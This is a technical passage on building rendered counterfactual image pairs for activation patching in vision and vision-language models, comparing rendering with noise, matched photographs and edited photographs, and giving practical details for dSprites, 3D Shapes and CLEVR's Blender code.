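# Rendered Synthetic Scenes as Exact Counterfactuals for Activation Patching in Vision Models

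## Rendered counterfactual pairs and activation patching

Activation patching is a method for finding which parts of a neural network carry a given piece of information. A researcher runs the network on two inputs that differ in a known way, copies some of its internal values, called activations, from one run into the other, and checks whether the output changes accordingly. For a network that takes images, the first input might be a picture of a red cube and a blue sphere on a grey floor. The second would have the same camera, lights, floor and sphere, but a green cube. A network that can name the cube's colour will output "red" for the first picture and "green" for the second. Some of the activations between the pixels and the output must account for this difference, and patching is a way to find them.

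It is hard to take two photographs that differ in only one respect. Someone who photographs a red cube, replaces it with a green one and takes a second photograph will usually have moved something slightly or lost some daylight. For most photographs in existing collections, nobody can return to the original scene. If a program draws the scene from a written description, a researcher can change one word of the description and draw it again. This description is the *scene specification*, which lists the objects and gives the shape, colour, size and position of each. The *nuisance settings* are everything else that affects the picture, such as the camera, the lights, the background and the renderer's random seed. A *rendered pair* is two images drawn with the same nuisance settings from specifications that differ in one chosen respect. In the cube example, the red-cube picture is the *original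 image* and the green-cube picture is the *counterfactual image*. Many papers call these "clean" and "corrupted", or "base" and "source".

### From pixels to tokens

The networks in question are mostly transformers. A transformer works on a sequence of vectors, called tokens, and text falls into such a sequence easily enough, but an image has to be cut up first. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, gave the recipe for what they named the vision transformer (ViT). Cut the image into squares of P by P pixels. An image of height H and width W gives N = HW/P² squares, so a picture 224 pixels on a side, cut into squares of 32 pixels, gives 49. Flatten each square into a list of pixel values, multiply the list by a learned matrix to get a vector of fixed length (768 numbers in the "Base" size), and add a second learned vector that depends only on where the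 square lay. The result is an *image token*. (Many papers call the squares "patches", an unlucky word next to "activation patching".)

A class token, or CLS token, is added at the front of the sequence. It doesn't represent any square of the image, and the network learns its starting value in training. After the last layer, a small classifier computes scores for the possible labels from the CLS token's vector alone. Anything the network computes about the cube can therefore affect the answer only if it reaches the CLS token.

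Each layer in between does two things to the vector z of every token:

z′ = z + Attention(Norm(z))

z″ = z′ + MLP(Norm(z′))

Norm rescales the vector, and the MLP is a small network that works on each token separately. Both steps add something to the existing vector. Researchers call this running sum at one token's position, from the first layer to the last, the *residual stream*. It is the coarsest thing one can patch at a single position, because it contains everything earlier layers have added there.

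Attention is the step that moves information between positions. Each layer has several *attention heads*, twelve in the Base size. For every token, each head computes a set of weights over all the tokens and adds to that token a mixture of vectors in proportion to the weights. Dosovitskiy and colleagues point out that these layers are global, whereas a convolutional network has locality built into every layer. So the token over the blue sphere can pick up information about the cube as early as the first layer.

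A vision-language model (VLM) feeds the output of such a vision encoder into a language model. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a typical design, in which a ViT processes the image. A two-layer network, the merger, then compresses each 2 × 2 block of the ViT's outputs into one image token whose length matches the language model's vectors. The language model processes these image tokens together with the question's text tokens. The final layer's vector at the last text token determines the probabilities of the next word of the answer, so this token has the same role as the CLS token in a classifier.

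Other model families take in images differently. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes that Llama-3.2-Vision has dedicated cross-attention layers for the image, so code written to patch one family must be rewritten for another. Even within Qwen3-VL, image information enters the language model at more than one point, because the model also adds features from three intermediate levels of the vision encoder to the language model's first three layers. This design is adapted from an earlier system called DeepStack.

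The result of patching "the image tokens" can therefore depend on which entrance is patched. In *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models*, Du, Nian and colleagues (2026) recoloured a single object in a photograph, 128 times over. They supplied the recoloured version either at the language model's input only or at the deeper layers only, with the original picture at the other entrance. In the 8B and 32B versions of Qwen3-VL, the edit at the input changed 65 to 74% of the answers about the recoloured object, and the edit at the deeper layers changed none. In the original DeepStack model, the figures were 5% at the input and 63% at the deeper layers. Someone who patched only DeepStack's input tokens would have wrongly concluded that image tokens hardly matter for colour.

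### Two runs and a copy

With the cube and the sphere, the procedure goes like this:

1. Run the model on the original image with the question "What colour is the cube?" and record how strongly it favours "red" over "green".
2. Run it on the counterfactual image with the same question, and store the activations.
3. Start the original image again. At a chosen layer, overwrite the activations at chosen positions with the stored ones from the same layer and the same positions.
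4. Let the run continue. The later layers now compute on a mixture of the two runs.
5. Compare the output with the outputs of the two untouched runs.

Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, write the third step as an equation. Let h(k) be the vector of token k at the chosen layer in the original run, h̃(k) the vector at the same place in the counterfactual run, and S the set of positions to overwrite. The patched run then continues from

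h′(k) = h̃(k) if k is in S, and h′(k) = h(k) otherwise.

If the answer changes from "red" to "green", the copied activations were enough to decide it, even though the rest of the run was still computed from a red cube. Researchers usually report how much of the gap between the two unpatched runs the copied activations close, as a fraction. If the answer doesn't change, the result is harder to interpret. The colour may be absent from those activations, it may be present but copied at a depth where the model has already used it, or colour information elsewhere in the network may outweigh it.

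We learn most from patching by varying S and the layer. Salazar and colleagues drew pairs of images of coloured shapes that differed in the object, its location or its relation to another object. They kept only the pairs for which the model got both images right, since otherwise there is no difference to trace. They then copied all the image tokens, all the text tokens of the question, or the last token. In Qwen3-VL-4B, when the question was which object the image showed, copying the image tokens switched the answer through most of the network's depth, and copying the question's text tokens did nothing at any layer. The last token apparently takes the object's identity straight from the image tokens. When the question was about a spatial relation, the image tokens lost their effect at intermediate layers and the text tokens gained it, so the information had moved into the representation of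 the question before the last token used it. When the researchers overwrote the text tokens at every layer at once, 98% of the answers about relations followed the text tokens, and none of the answers about object identity did.

S can also be a single attention head. Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, patched the outputs of individual heads at the last token of the prompt in Qwen2-VL-7B. The prompt was an unfinished caption that described one of two objects, and the model had to describe the other. In one kind of pair, the two objects swapped positions. In another, an object with different features replaced the one the model had to describe, in the same position. Swapping positions identified heads mostly in layers 18 to 21, while changing features identified heads mostly in layers 21 to 27. The model, prompt and procedure were the same, so the difference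 in heads was due to the choice of pair.

Where two runs have the same activations, copying one over the other changes nothing, so a patch can only expose parts of the network in which the runs differ. To test their code, Du and colleagues copy a run's activations back into the same run, which should leave the output unchanged.

Patching also transfers any other difference between the two images, along with the one the researcher cares about. To study object recognition in photographs, Salazar and colleagues paired pictures of different objects from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, under the same question. The pictures in such a pair differ in the object and in nearly everything else. When the answer flips, the researchers learn that the image tokens carry it, which is what they wanted to know, but not whether the object's shape, its colour, or the kitchen around it caused the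 change. Researchers can come closer to isolating one difference in photographs by adding noise to the image tokens, or by asking an image editor to change one thing and "preserve the same background, lighting, object size, and camera angle", as *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) does. These methods have their own drawbacks. Rendering prevents the problem when the images are made, and showing exactly how takes a little formalism.

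### The pair as a counterfactual

Write an image as

x = g(z, u)

where g is the drawing program, z the scene specification and u the nuisance settings. For the running example, z says that there is a large red cube on the left and a small blue sphere on the right, and u gives the camera position, the lamps, the grey of the floor and the random seed. The counterfactual image is

x′ = g(z′, u)

where z′ agrees with z except in one attribute, here the colour of the cube. The u is the same u. That repetition is the whole content of the word "counterfactual", which asks for more than some picture or other with a green cube in it.

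The word comes from the theory of causation. Pearl (2013), in *Structural counterfactuals*, starts from a model with two sets of variables. The background variables U are conditions that the model does not explain. Each of the remaining variables V has an equation that computes it from the others and from U. Once the values u of the background variables are known, all the rest follow. The sentence "Y would be y had X been x, in situation u" then has a definite meaning. Delete the equation for X, write the constant x in its place, leave every other equation alone, and solve for Y with the same u. When u is unknown and there is only some evidence e about what happened, Pearl gives three steps:

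- *Abduction*: use the evidence to update the probabilities of the background conditions, from P(u) to P(u | e).
- *Action*: replace the equation for X with X = x.
- *Prediction*: compute Y in the altered model, using the updated probabilities.

Skipping abduction and asking only what happens in general when X is x loses information about the particular case. Pearl (2019), in *Sufficient Causes*, gives a small example in which a player bets on a fair coin and wins a dollar for a right guess. The chance of winning is one half whichever side the player picks, so the choice has no effect on the expected winnings. But a player who has just won can say with certainty that the other guess would have lost, because the win shows how the coin fell, and that determines the result of either guess.

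In a scene generator, u corresponds to the coin. An image g(z′, u′), with the cube green and the camera and lamps redrawn, shows what scenes with green cubes look like in general, but not what *this* scene would have looked like with a green cube. A patch from that image would carry a new camera angle along with the new colour. Averaging over many such pairs makes the final score less noisy, but the activations copied in each run still reflect both changes.

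Abduction is the hard step for a photograph, because one would have to recover the lens, the lamps, the materials and whatever lay behind the objects from a grid of pixels before changing anything. Some work on deep generative models attempts this. Pawlowski, Castro and Glocker (2020), in *Deep Structural Causal Models for Tractable Counterfactual Inference*, treat inferring the background noise as the crucial step that earlier deep-learning methods lacked. They trained networks to do it on images derived from handwritten digits and on brain scans, where the range of possible scenes is narrow. *Benchmarking Counterfactual Image Generation* (2024) lists what such models have to assume, including a causal graph known in advance and mechanisms that can be run backwards. Running them backwards may not give a unique result, because one observation is generally compatible with a distribution of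 noise values, and so with a distribution of counterfactuals, as *Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models* (2023) explains. For example, a photograph of a red cube has many equally legitimate green-cube versions, and no measurement of the photograph can narrow them to one.

Whoever rendered the original image has a record of u, so P(u | e) puts all its weight on one known value, and abduction only requires looking that value up. Action means editing the colour field of one object, and prediction means running the drawing program again. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, describes prediction as a computation that uses the inferred noise "as the random seed" in the modified model, which is almost literally what the code does when the model is a renderer.

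Keeping the seed is not always enough to hold the rest of the scene fixed. Suppose a program picks the cube's colour at random and then jitters the camera. If the researcher sets the colour by hand, the program skips one random draw, and the same seed now produces a different camera position. A program that jitters the camera first would produce the same range of scenes, but setting the colour would leave the camera unchanged. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* states the general fact that two structural models can share a graph and behave identically under every intervention, yet disagree about counterfactuals. This is a serious worry with photographs, because nobody has the true model. With a renderer, the program is the model, so the researcher can solve the problem by recording the values that make up u (the camera's coordinates, the strength of each lamp) as well as the seed that generated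 them.

### What "exact" covers

People who use rendered pairs often call them exact. The word can refer to three separate claims, of which one is true, one is often false, and one is not guaranteed.

The counterfactual is exact in the generator's variables. As long as u was held fixed, the two records differ in exactly one field by construction. Editing a photograph cannot guarantee this.

Changing the cube's colour can also change pixels outside the cube. If the sphere is polished, the cube's reflection in it turns from red to green. If the renderer models light bouncing between surfaces, the floor beside the cube changes tint too. Editing the cube's position or shape also changes its shadow. These changes belong in the counterfactual. *Counterfactual Self-Evolving Agents for Evidence-Grounded Reasoning* (2026) states the rule in Pearl's terms: with the same background state, a variable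 keeps its value unless there is a causal path to it from whatever changed. There is such a path from the cube's colour to the reflection, but not to the sphere's position. A picture with a green cube and a red reflection would share more pixels with the original but would be a worse counterfactual, because no setting of the lamps and surfaces produces it.

The reflection complicates patching, though. If a researcher copies only the tokens over the cube, the tokens over the sphere still contain the reflection of a red cube. If the answer then moves only part of the way to "green", the leftover red may be the reason, but the researcher can't tell from the result alone. Subtracting one image from the other shows which squares differ, and therefore which image tokens start out different. Fewer tokens differ when the surfaces are matt, and only the tokens over the object differ when the scene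 consists of flat shapes drawn without lighting.

Even then, the pair may differ in more than one respect for the network. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, give a clean example. They fine-tuned a ViT to count black shapes that fill whole squares of the image grid, with no shadows or shading. One image contained a small square and a longer rectangle, and its partner contained only the square, which was identical in both, pixel for pixel. Copying a middle-layer token over that square from the two-object run into the one-object run changed the predicted count from 1 to 2, and the reverse copy changed it from 2 to 1. Attention had already spread information about the number of objects into that token. The evidence comes from 20 pairs and a single small model trained on these drawings, so this may well happen at different layers in other settings. The mechanism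 is general, because every ViT has global attention. Du and colleagues give the same warning about their own experiments on VLMs, where the tokens inside an object's bounding box "can carry information from outside the box".

Apart from this spreading, one field in the specification can correspond to several properties of the picture. Green paint usually comes out lighter than red paint of the same saturation, so changing the colour also changes the brightness and the contrast with the floor. Relations between objects change too. In the synthetic images of Du and colleagues, the edit always gives the altered object the colour of the other one, so a picture with two colours becomes a picture with one. An attention head that registered only whether the two objects match would respond to such a pair just as a head for colour would. Turning the red cube green, rather than the blue of the sphere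 beside it, avoids this problem. Ruling out brightness as well requires further pairs in which the brightness changes and the hue does not. No number of pairs can establish whether a network trained on photographs processes two solids on a grey floor the way it processes photographs, which is the separate problem of the domain gap.

Within a single pair, Du and colleagues apply each intervention twice, once with a question about the edited object and once with a question about the unchanged one, and report how far each answer moves towards the new colour. If activations copied from the positions covering the cube also push the answer about the sphere towards "green", they carry something less specific than the cube's colour. The researchers note that a larger shift for the edited object means only that its answer moved more, since the other answer may have moved too. Their design limits this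 test because the unchanged object in the synthetic images already has the new colour. A push towards that colour therefore cannot alter a correct answer about the object and shows only in the underlying probabilities. If the cube were green and the sphere blue, the same push could make the model call the sphere green.

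## When to render a pair instead of adding noise or editing a photograph

Most vision models are trained on photographs, so researchers have a good reason to start from a photograph. To get the second input, they add noise to the image tokens, find another photograph that matches the first, or edit the first one. In the notation x = g(z, u), the last two methods should change one part of z and keep u fixed. A photograph comes with no record of u, so researchers need other evidence that u stayed the same. Published studies differ a lot in how much of this evidence they provide.

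### Noise on the image tokens

Adding noise is the easiest option because it needs no second image. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* asked five VLMs whether a named object appeared in a photograph. It added normally distributed noise to every image token, with a standard deviation three times that of the tokens. It then restored one attention or MLP step at a time to its value from the run without noise, and measured how far the model's preference for the correct answer recovered.

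Adding noise keeps the question fixed but changes everything about the picture at once. The researchers confirmed that the noise lowered accuracy to about 50%, which is chance for a yes-or-no question, so it did destroy the visual information. The drop in accuracy doesn't show whether the rest of the network was still working normally.

Suppose one coordinate of the image tokens varies with standard deviation σ. Adding independent noise of 3σ raises the variance from σ² to σ² + 9σ² = 10σ², so a typical token lies √10, or about 3.2, times as far from the average as before. The Norm step rescales the tokens, but noise still makes up nine tenths of the variation. The noise also lacks the regularities of real image tokens. For example, neighbouring squares of a photograph tend to resemble each other, while independent noise differs from square to square. The later layers were trained on tokens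 with these regularities, and training did not determine how they respond to tokens without them. Researchers call such activations *off distribution*.

A run can therefore fail for "boring reasons like throwing the model off distribution" (*how to think about activation patching*, Alignment Forum). Restoring a step that brings the vectors back into their normal range might then improve the answer even if that step carries no information about the object, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that it does.

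The most careful comparison comes from language models. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared noise, also at three standard deviations, with replacing the key words by similar ones. "The Eiffel Tower is in" became "The Colosseum is in", an ordinary prompt with its own answer, much like a rendered counterfactual. On 145 pairs of factual prompts, they restored the MLP outputs of GPT-2 XL at the last token of the subject, five neighbouring layers at a time. With noise, the effect peaked clearly around layer 16. With word replacement, the peak hardly stood out. Across different window sizes, the noise peak was two to five times as high as the word-replacement peak. This difference matters because Meng and colleagues had earlier used noise to argue that the model recalls facts in the early-to-middle MLP layers.

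The two methods also picked out different attention heads. GPT-2 small was given sentences to complete, such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to". One head normally helps by detecting that a name occurs twice, but under noise it appeared to make the answer worse. Zhang and Nanda found that the head's usual attention pattern had largely disappeared. They suspect that the noise broke the head, because it is in the first layer and reads the noised vectors directly.

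They call this evidence tentative and say they are not claiming that results obtained with noise are illusory. On some arithmetic tasks in another model, word replacement gave the sharper peak. Later papers have sometimes overstated the finding. For example, *What Do VLMs NOTICE?* (Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues, 2025) cites it as a demonstration that noise can lead to "illusory" results.

Language model researchers then largely stopped using noise, according to Heimersheim and Nanda's *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), which recommends pairs of prompts instead. One reason they give is that the result depends heavily on the noise level. With slightly less noise than Meng and colleagues used, the model could still find the right answer. Vision research has been slower to change, as the hallucination study shows. Golovanevsky and colleagues compared noise with pairs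 of photographs in BLIP, an older VLM. Only the last MLP layer appeared important when they used noise, whereas the middle ones did when they used pairs. They see this as support for pairs, because studies of language models also find the middle layers important. That's a weak argument, since nobody knows which layers matter in BLIP, but the disagreement does show that the choice of second input can determine the result.

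The hallucination study also has evidence that doesn't depend on noise. When its researchers scaled down the components they had linked to hallucination, the models hallucinated 40 to 76% less often on unaltered photographs, with almost no loss of accuracy. Scaling down randomly chosen components, which they tried in three of the models, did not help. So the method did find components that matter for hallucination, but it is less clear what information those components carry.

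Other components pushed towards the correct answer when the model was right, and towards the wrong answer when it hallucinated. The researchers conclude that the language patterns the model learned have changed what these components encode. But they also point out that restoring an activation from the undisturbed run pulls the output towards that run's answer, whether right or wrong. The same reversal could therefore occur in components that carry only the model's answer and no information about the object. Two rendered kitchens, identical except that one has a fork, would help to separate these explanations, because any difference in activations would come from the fork.

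### Matched photographs

Golovanevsky and colleagues adapted word replacement to images by pairing photographs from collections that already have detailed labels. They call these Semantic Image Pairs. One collection describes each picture by a subject, a verb and an object, so "puppy, lying, grass" can be paired with "goat, lying, grass". The others label the states of objects, such as modern and ancient buildings, and the emotions on faces. Both members of a pair are real photographs, so the activations stay in their normal range.

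Only the labels match, though. The grass could be a lawn in one picture and a hillside in the other, with a different camera and different weather. The patch copies any information about the background along with information about the object, so a head that responds to farmyards could pass for one that detects goats. Golovanevsky and colleagues acknowledge that backgrounds vary, but argue that this does little harm because image encoders recognise objects in many settings. A model can recognise a puppy on any lawn, however, and still represent the lawn in its activations.

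A partial check is to ask the model about everything that should have stayed the same, such as what the animal is lying on. Using several goat pictures for each puppy also helps, because accidental differences tend to average out. But adding more pairs won't remove systematic differences, such as goats appearing in farmyards more often than puppies do.

Matched photographs also restrict where one can patch. The square that covers the puppy's ear in one picture may cover the sky in the other, so copying individual image tokens between them has no clear meaning. Golovanevsky and colleagues instead patched at words of the prompt, where the positions do correspond. They used only questions that the model had answered correctly. On the puppy-and-goat collection, BLIP scored only 16% under their strict scoring, so their results for that collection describe the minority of pictures that BLIP could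 handle. They suggest taking future pairs from photographs of birds and cars, and from CLEVR and ShapeWorld, two collections of computer-generated scenes.

### Edited photographs

Editing a photograph keeps the camera and most of the background the same, so image tokens in the original and edited versions correspond. How much changes beyond the intended edit depends on the editing tool, and subtracting one image from the other can measure part of that change.

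In *From Local Evidence to Safety Verdicts*, Dehghan Tarzjani, Wijewardena and colleagues (2026) built 60 pairs of images in which changing one region changes whether "yes" is a safe answer to a harmless question, such as "Can I swim here now?" A mask marks the region that was meant to change. They compared the pixels outside the mask and found them identical in 14 pairs. In the other 46, the generative editor had also altered other parts of the picture.

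In three VLMs, copying the marked region's image tokens changed the safety verdict when done in the language model's earlier layers, and copying the last token changed it in later layers. The unwanted differences affect the last-token result more. A patch restricted to the region excludes most differences outside it, although the vision encoder may have spread some of them into the region's tokens. The last token can draw on the whole picture, so if the editor had also darkened the sky, and the sky influenced the verdict, the researcher would wrongly credit that influence to the marked region. Repeating the analysis on the 14 clean pairs would show whether this matters. Pasting the edited region into the untouched photograph would make everything outside the mask identical, but it may leave a visible seam.

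Removing an object is a larger edit. Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026), in *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models*, used an inpainting model to replace objects in COCO photographs with plausible background. Using 50 images, they copied the output of one attention head at a time from the run with the object into the run without it. Only a few heads had large effects, mostly in layers 11 to 16 of the LLaVA models and 16 to 22 of InternVL.

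The paper uses only photographs in which the model found the object before its removal and not afterwards. This filter is sensible because VLMs sometimes report an object based only on its surroundings, but it doesn't establish that the edited picture looks like a scene that never contained the object. A shadow that falls outside the mask remains, and the fill may have its own texture. A head that responds to the fill could then be mistaken for one that responds to the missing object. To test for this, one could inpaint an empty stretch of wall of the same size and see which heads react. It would help to know exactly which inpainting tool was used, but the paper calls it diffusion-based in one place and elsewhere names LaMa, which uses Fourier convolutions.

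Even perfectly removing an object takes away its shape, colour and size together, and lowers the number of objects by one. Removal can show which heads respond to the presence of a dog, but not which of them respond to its colour. Schaumlöffel and colleagues did support their ranking with a test that needs no second image, in which switching off the highest-ranked heads damaged localization much more than switching off heads with scores near zero.

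Recolouring changes less, at least in principle. In *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026) used pictures of familiar objects in unfamiliar colours, such as a blue banana, together with versions in the usual colour. They copied the activations at a chosen layer from the yellow-banana run into the blue-banana run. When they copied all positions, 60 to 84% of the answers switched from the colour in the picture to the usual one, depending on the model. This result is less informative than the breakdown by position, because once every position at a layer holds the values from the yellow-banana run, the later layers have no other input and should give that run's answer. Copying only the image tokens produced most or all of the effect in every model they patched, and copying only the text tokens produced almost none.

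Recolouring a familiar object changes both its colour and whether the image matches what the model has learned about that object. Subtracting the images outside the object and comparing the brightness inside it will not detect the second change. If a banana is recoloured blue, a search for the components that carry colour might instead find components that respond to the mismatch. If patching then switches the model's answer to "yellow", that does not show that the model answered from memory, because the copied image tokens also show yellow. One could instead recolour the banana twice, blue and green, and patch between the two unusual versions. A rendered cube avoids the problem because cubes have no usual colour.

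The conflict between what a model sees and what it remembers can be studied with a single image. Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, kept the recoloured picture and changed the question from what colour this strawberry is to what colour strawberries usually are. They patched between the two runs at the last token. Switching off 2.5 to 4.8% of the attention heads then flipped 68 to 96% of the answers about strawberries in general, but at most 7.5% of the answers about the strawberry in the picture. Some heads may respond to the wording, since the two questions differ in several words, but this is still the better-controlled comparison for studying how a model chooses between sight and memory.

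### Choosing the second input

Rendering is the best choice when the attribute can be named in a scene specification, as colour, shape, position and number can, and the model solves the task on rendered images. Measuring the model's accuracy on a few rendered images before building hundreds of pairs is worthwhile, because low accuracy is a good reason to go back to photographs.

Photographs are better when the question concerns something the generator can't draw faithfully. A program that draws simple solids can't show the difference between two species of sparrow, or between fresh and stale bread, and a crude imitation would test the model on something else. Photographs are also better when context matters. Studying why a model reports a fork that isn't there requires photographs of the kind of kitchen in which it makes that mistake. The pairs that Schaumlöffel and colleagues discarded,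 in which the model still reported the object after its removal, would be a good starting point.

A few operations on photographs, such as flipping them left to right, are fully known, but they suit only a few questions. For other questions, the choice of method depends on what one wants to find out and which check one can carry out.

| What one wants to find out | Second input | Check before patching | Likely mistake if the check fails |
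|---|---|---|---|
| Which components carry an object's colour, shape or position, or the number of objects, when the model solves the rendered task | Rendered pair | Compare the two scene specifications and the recorded nuisance settings | Crediting the attribute with the effect of a moved camera or lamp |
| The same, when the model fails on rendered images | Photograph with one region edited or recoloured | Subtract the images outside the mask and compare brightness inside it | Crediting the attribute with the editor's side effects |
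| Whether the model relies on an object or on its surroundings | Photograph with the object inpainted | Subtract the images outside the mask, look for leftover shadows, and inpaint an empty area for comparison | Mistaking a response to the fill for a response to the missing object |
| Which components carry texture or a fine-grained category | Matched photographs, with several partners for each | Ask the model about the labels that should be the same | Mistaking a response to the background for a response to the category |
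| Whether an answer comes from the picture or from memory | The same picture with a different question | Confirm that the model answers both questions correctly | Tracing a conflict that the model never resolved |
| Which layers carry any image information at all | Noise on the image tokens | Try several noise levels and repeat the analysis with a pair of images | Mistaking damage to the network for missing information |

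## Choosing a scene generator: sprites, CLEVR-style renderers and 3D engines

Scene generators range from a twenty-line script that draws coloured squares to the engine of a commercial video game. More realistic tools produce images closer to the photographs most vision models learned from. But patching depends on knowing what differs between the two images, and a single change to the scene specification affects more parts of a realistic image. Turning a polished red cube green in a furnished kitchen also changes its reflection in the kettle, whereas recolouring a flat square changes only the square.

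It also matters whether the tool is a dataset or a generator. A dataset is a finished collection of images, and it contains a rendered pair only if its makers drew both scenes with the same nuisance settings. A generator is the program that draws the images, so its users can draw the counterfactual to any of its scenes. The two often share a name. "CLEVR", for example, can mean 100,000 downloadable images or the code that made them, and the code is far more useful for patching.

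### Flat shapes and dSprites

The simplest generator is a short script that paints shapes on a blank canvas. The images of black squares in Huang and Chang's counting experiment are an example. Such scenes have no camera or lights, so u includes only the background colour and the order in which the script paints the shapes. The researcher can add or remove objects and set the shape, colour, size and position of each one separately. The script can easily make masks, which mark the pixels that belong to each object, by painting each shape alone on an empty canvas. An ordinary processor can draw thousands of these images a minute.

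Experiments on a single flat shape can use the existing *dSprites* dataset instead of a new rendering script. Matthey, Higgins and colleagues (2017) released it to test whether unsupervised learning can separate the factors behind an image. Each image is 64 × 64 pixels and shows one white shape on a black background. The dataset contains every combination of 3 shapes (square, ellipse and heart), 6 sizes, 40 orientations, 32 horizontal positions and 32 vertical positions exactly once, without noise, for a total of 3 × 6 × 40 × 32 × 32 = 737,280 images. Because the set is complete, changing any one factor of an image to another value in the dataset gives an image that is also in the dataset.

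To find the partner, one needs only the order of the images. Google's *dSprites* (2017), a notebook for loading the data, explains that the order works like counting. Image 0 has the first value of every factor. The next image moves the shape one step vertically. After 32 images the vertical position returns to its first value and the horizontal position goes up by one, and so on through orientation, size and shape. Each factor therefore has a fixed step, equal to the product of the numbers of values of all the faster-changing factors:

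| Factor | Number of values | Step in the index |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 3 | 245,760 |
| Size | 6 | 40,960 |
| Orientation | 40 | 1,024 |
| Horizontal position | 32 | 32 |
| Vertical position | 32 | 1 |

Counting the values of each factor from 0, the index of an image is

index = 245,760 · shape + 40,960 · size + 1,024 · orientation + 32 · x + y

The square (shape 0) at the largest size (5), unrotated (0), at x = 10 and y = 16 has index 204,800 + 320 + 16 = 205,136. The heart (shape 2) with the same size, orientation and position is two shape steps further on, at 205,136 + 491,520 = 696,656. Adding 320 to the square's index instead moves the square ten places horizontally.

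The 40 orientation values run from 0 to 2π with both ends included, so the first and last are the same angle, although Matthey and colleagues write that they chose the values to make all the images different. A square also looks the same after a quarter turn, so turning it ten steps, or about 92 degrees, looks like a turn of about 2 degrees. A researcher who takes this for a large change and finds that patching has no effect will attribute the result to the model rather than to the images. Subtracting one image from the other before using the pair reveals the problem.

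dSprites has no colour, since every shape is white, and it never shows two objects together. Its completeness depends on this simplicity. Two independent sprites would have 737,280² possible combinations, or about 544 billion. Multi-dSprites, a later collection that puts several coloured sprites on one canvas, is therefore a random sample, and two of its images will almost never form a pair. For several flat objects, writing the script is easier than searching the dataset.

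### A room with one object

*3D Shapes Dataset* (Burgess and Kim, 2018) extended the complete grid to three dimensions. Each picture shows one object in a simple room. The factors are the hues of the floor, the wall and the object (10 values each), the object's size (8), its shape (4) and the orientation (15), which give 480,000 colour images, again 64 pixels on a side. The look-up works as before, with orientation changing fastest, then shape, then size. Changing the object's hue by one step therefore moves the index by 15 × 4 × 8 = 480, while one step of the wall's hue moves it by 4,800 and one step of the floor's by 48,000.

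The three hues make this set useful even though each image has only one object. A patch between two images that differ only in the object's hue should change the answer about the object but not the answers about the wall and the floor. dSprites doesn't allow this kind of test. This set's download contains only images and factor values, not masks, but subtracting two images that differ only in the object's hue gives a good approximation of the object's mask.

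Some control is already lost, however, because changing one field of the specification no longer affects only the object's original pixels. A larger object hides more of the wall and floor, and a change of shape alters the shading as well as the outline.

Both datasets include only the values their makers chose, so a researcher can't get a cube halfway between two of the eight sizes or a sharper version of any image. Most models need inputs larger than 64 × 64 pixels. Enlarging both images in a pair by the same deterministic method keeps the comparison fair, but enlarging to 224 × 224 stretches each original pixel across 3.5 pixels in each direction. This blurs the image, so it's worth checking that the model can still name the shape.

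### CLEVR and its Blender code

*CLEVR* (Johnson, Li and colleagues, 2016) tests how well models answer questions about images of simple scenes. Each scene has three to ten objects on a plain floor. Each object is a cube, sphere or cylinder, large or small, made of shiny metal or matt rubber, and in one of eight colours. That gives 96 kinds of object, so three objects in a given order have 96³, or about 885,000, possible combinations, not counting their positions.

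Two of the 100,000 released images might happen to have object lists that differ in only one attribute, but they would still not be a rendered pair. The program placed the objects at random in each scene and moved the camera and lamps slightly at random for each image. As with the puppy and goat photographs, the rest of the picture would differ even where the labels agree.

The code can make proper pairs with little work. It runs inside Blender, a free 3D graphics program that Python scripts can control. According to *CLEVR Image Generation*, the guide that accompanies the code, the program loads a base scene with a floor, a camera and several lamps, and shifts the camera and lamps. It then places the objects one by one, checks that none is fully hidden, and renders the image. A scene file saved at the end contains all the results of these random choices, and a pair generator can start from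 there:

1. Generate the first scene with `--save_blendfiles 1`. Blender then stores the complete scene, including the shifted camera and lamps, in a file that can exceed 5 MB.
2. Open this file with a short script that sets the renderer's sampling seed and the number of samples to fixed values.
3. Render the scene without any edit. This is the original image.
4. Change one field of one object, make the same change in the JSON file that lists the objects, and render again. This is the counterfactual image.
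5. Reload the unedited scene, render it a second time, and subtract the result from the original image. The difference should be zero everywhere.

Setting `--camera_jitter`, `--key_light_jitter`, `--fill_light_jitter` and `--back_light_jitter` to 0 also turns the jitter off, so every image in the experiment has the same camera and lamps. This is convenient for a first test, but the result may hold only for that viewpoint. Leaving the jitter on and saving the scene gives each pair its own viewpoint, which both images share.

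Saving the scene is more reliable than fixing the program's random seed, because an edit can change the later random draws. CLEVR's placement procedure makes this problem worse. The program rejects a position that is too close to another object, and after too many failures it deletes all the objects and starts again. Making a cube larger could therefore cause one more failure and produce an entirely different scene. CLEVR's guide also lists no option for setting a random seed.

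The sampling seed in step 2 is a different setting and does need to be the same for both images. Cycles, the Blender renderer that CLEVR uses, estimates each pixel by following light along randomly chosen paths and averaging the results. The released images used 512 samples per pixel, and the guide recommends 64 while developing. Random error falls with the square root of the number of samples, so 64 samples give about 2.8 times (√8) as much noise as 512. If the two images have different sampling seeds, this noise differs in nearly every pixel, and no image token starts out identical in the two runs. With the same seed, the noise is the same wherever the light paths don't involve the edited object.

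Editing the field takes more work for some attributes than others. Colour is easiest, because each material has a single colour input. To change a shape, the script loads the new shape from its own file and gives it the old object's position, size and material. The shape files contain objects centred on the origin, so enlarging a cube pushes its lower part through the floor, and the script must raise the cube by the distance it extends below the floor. After moving an object, the script must rerun the placement checks, since the program ran them only on the original layout. Deleting an object changes the count and leaves the other objects where they were.

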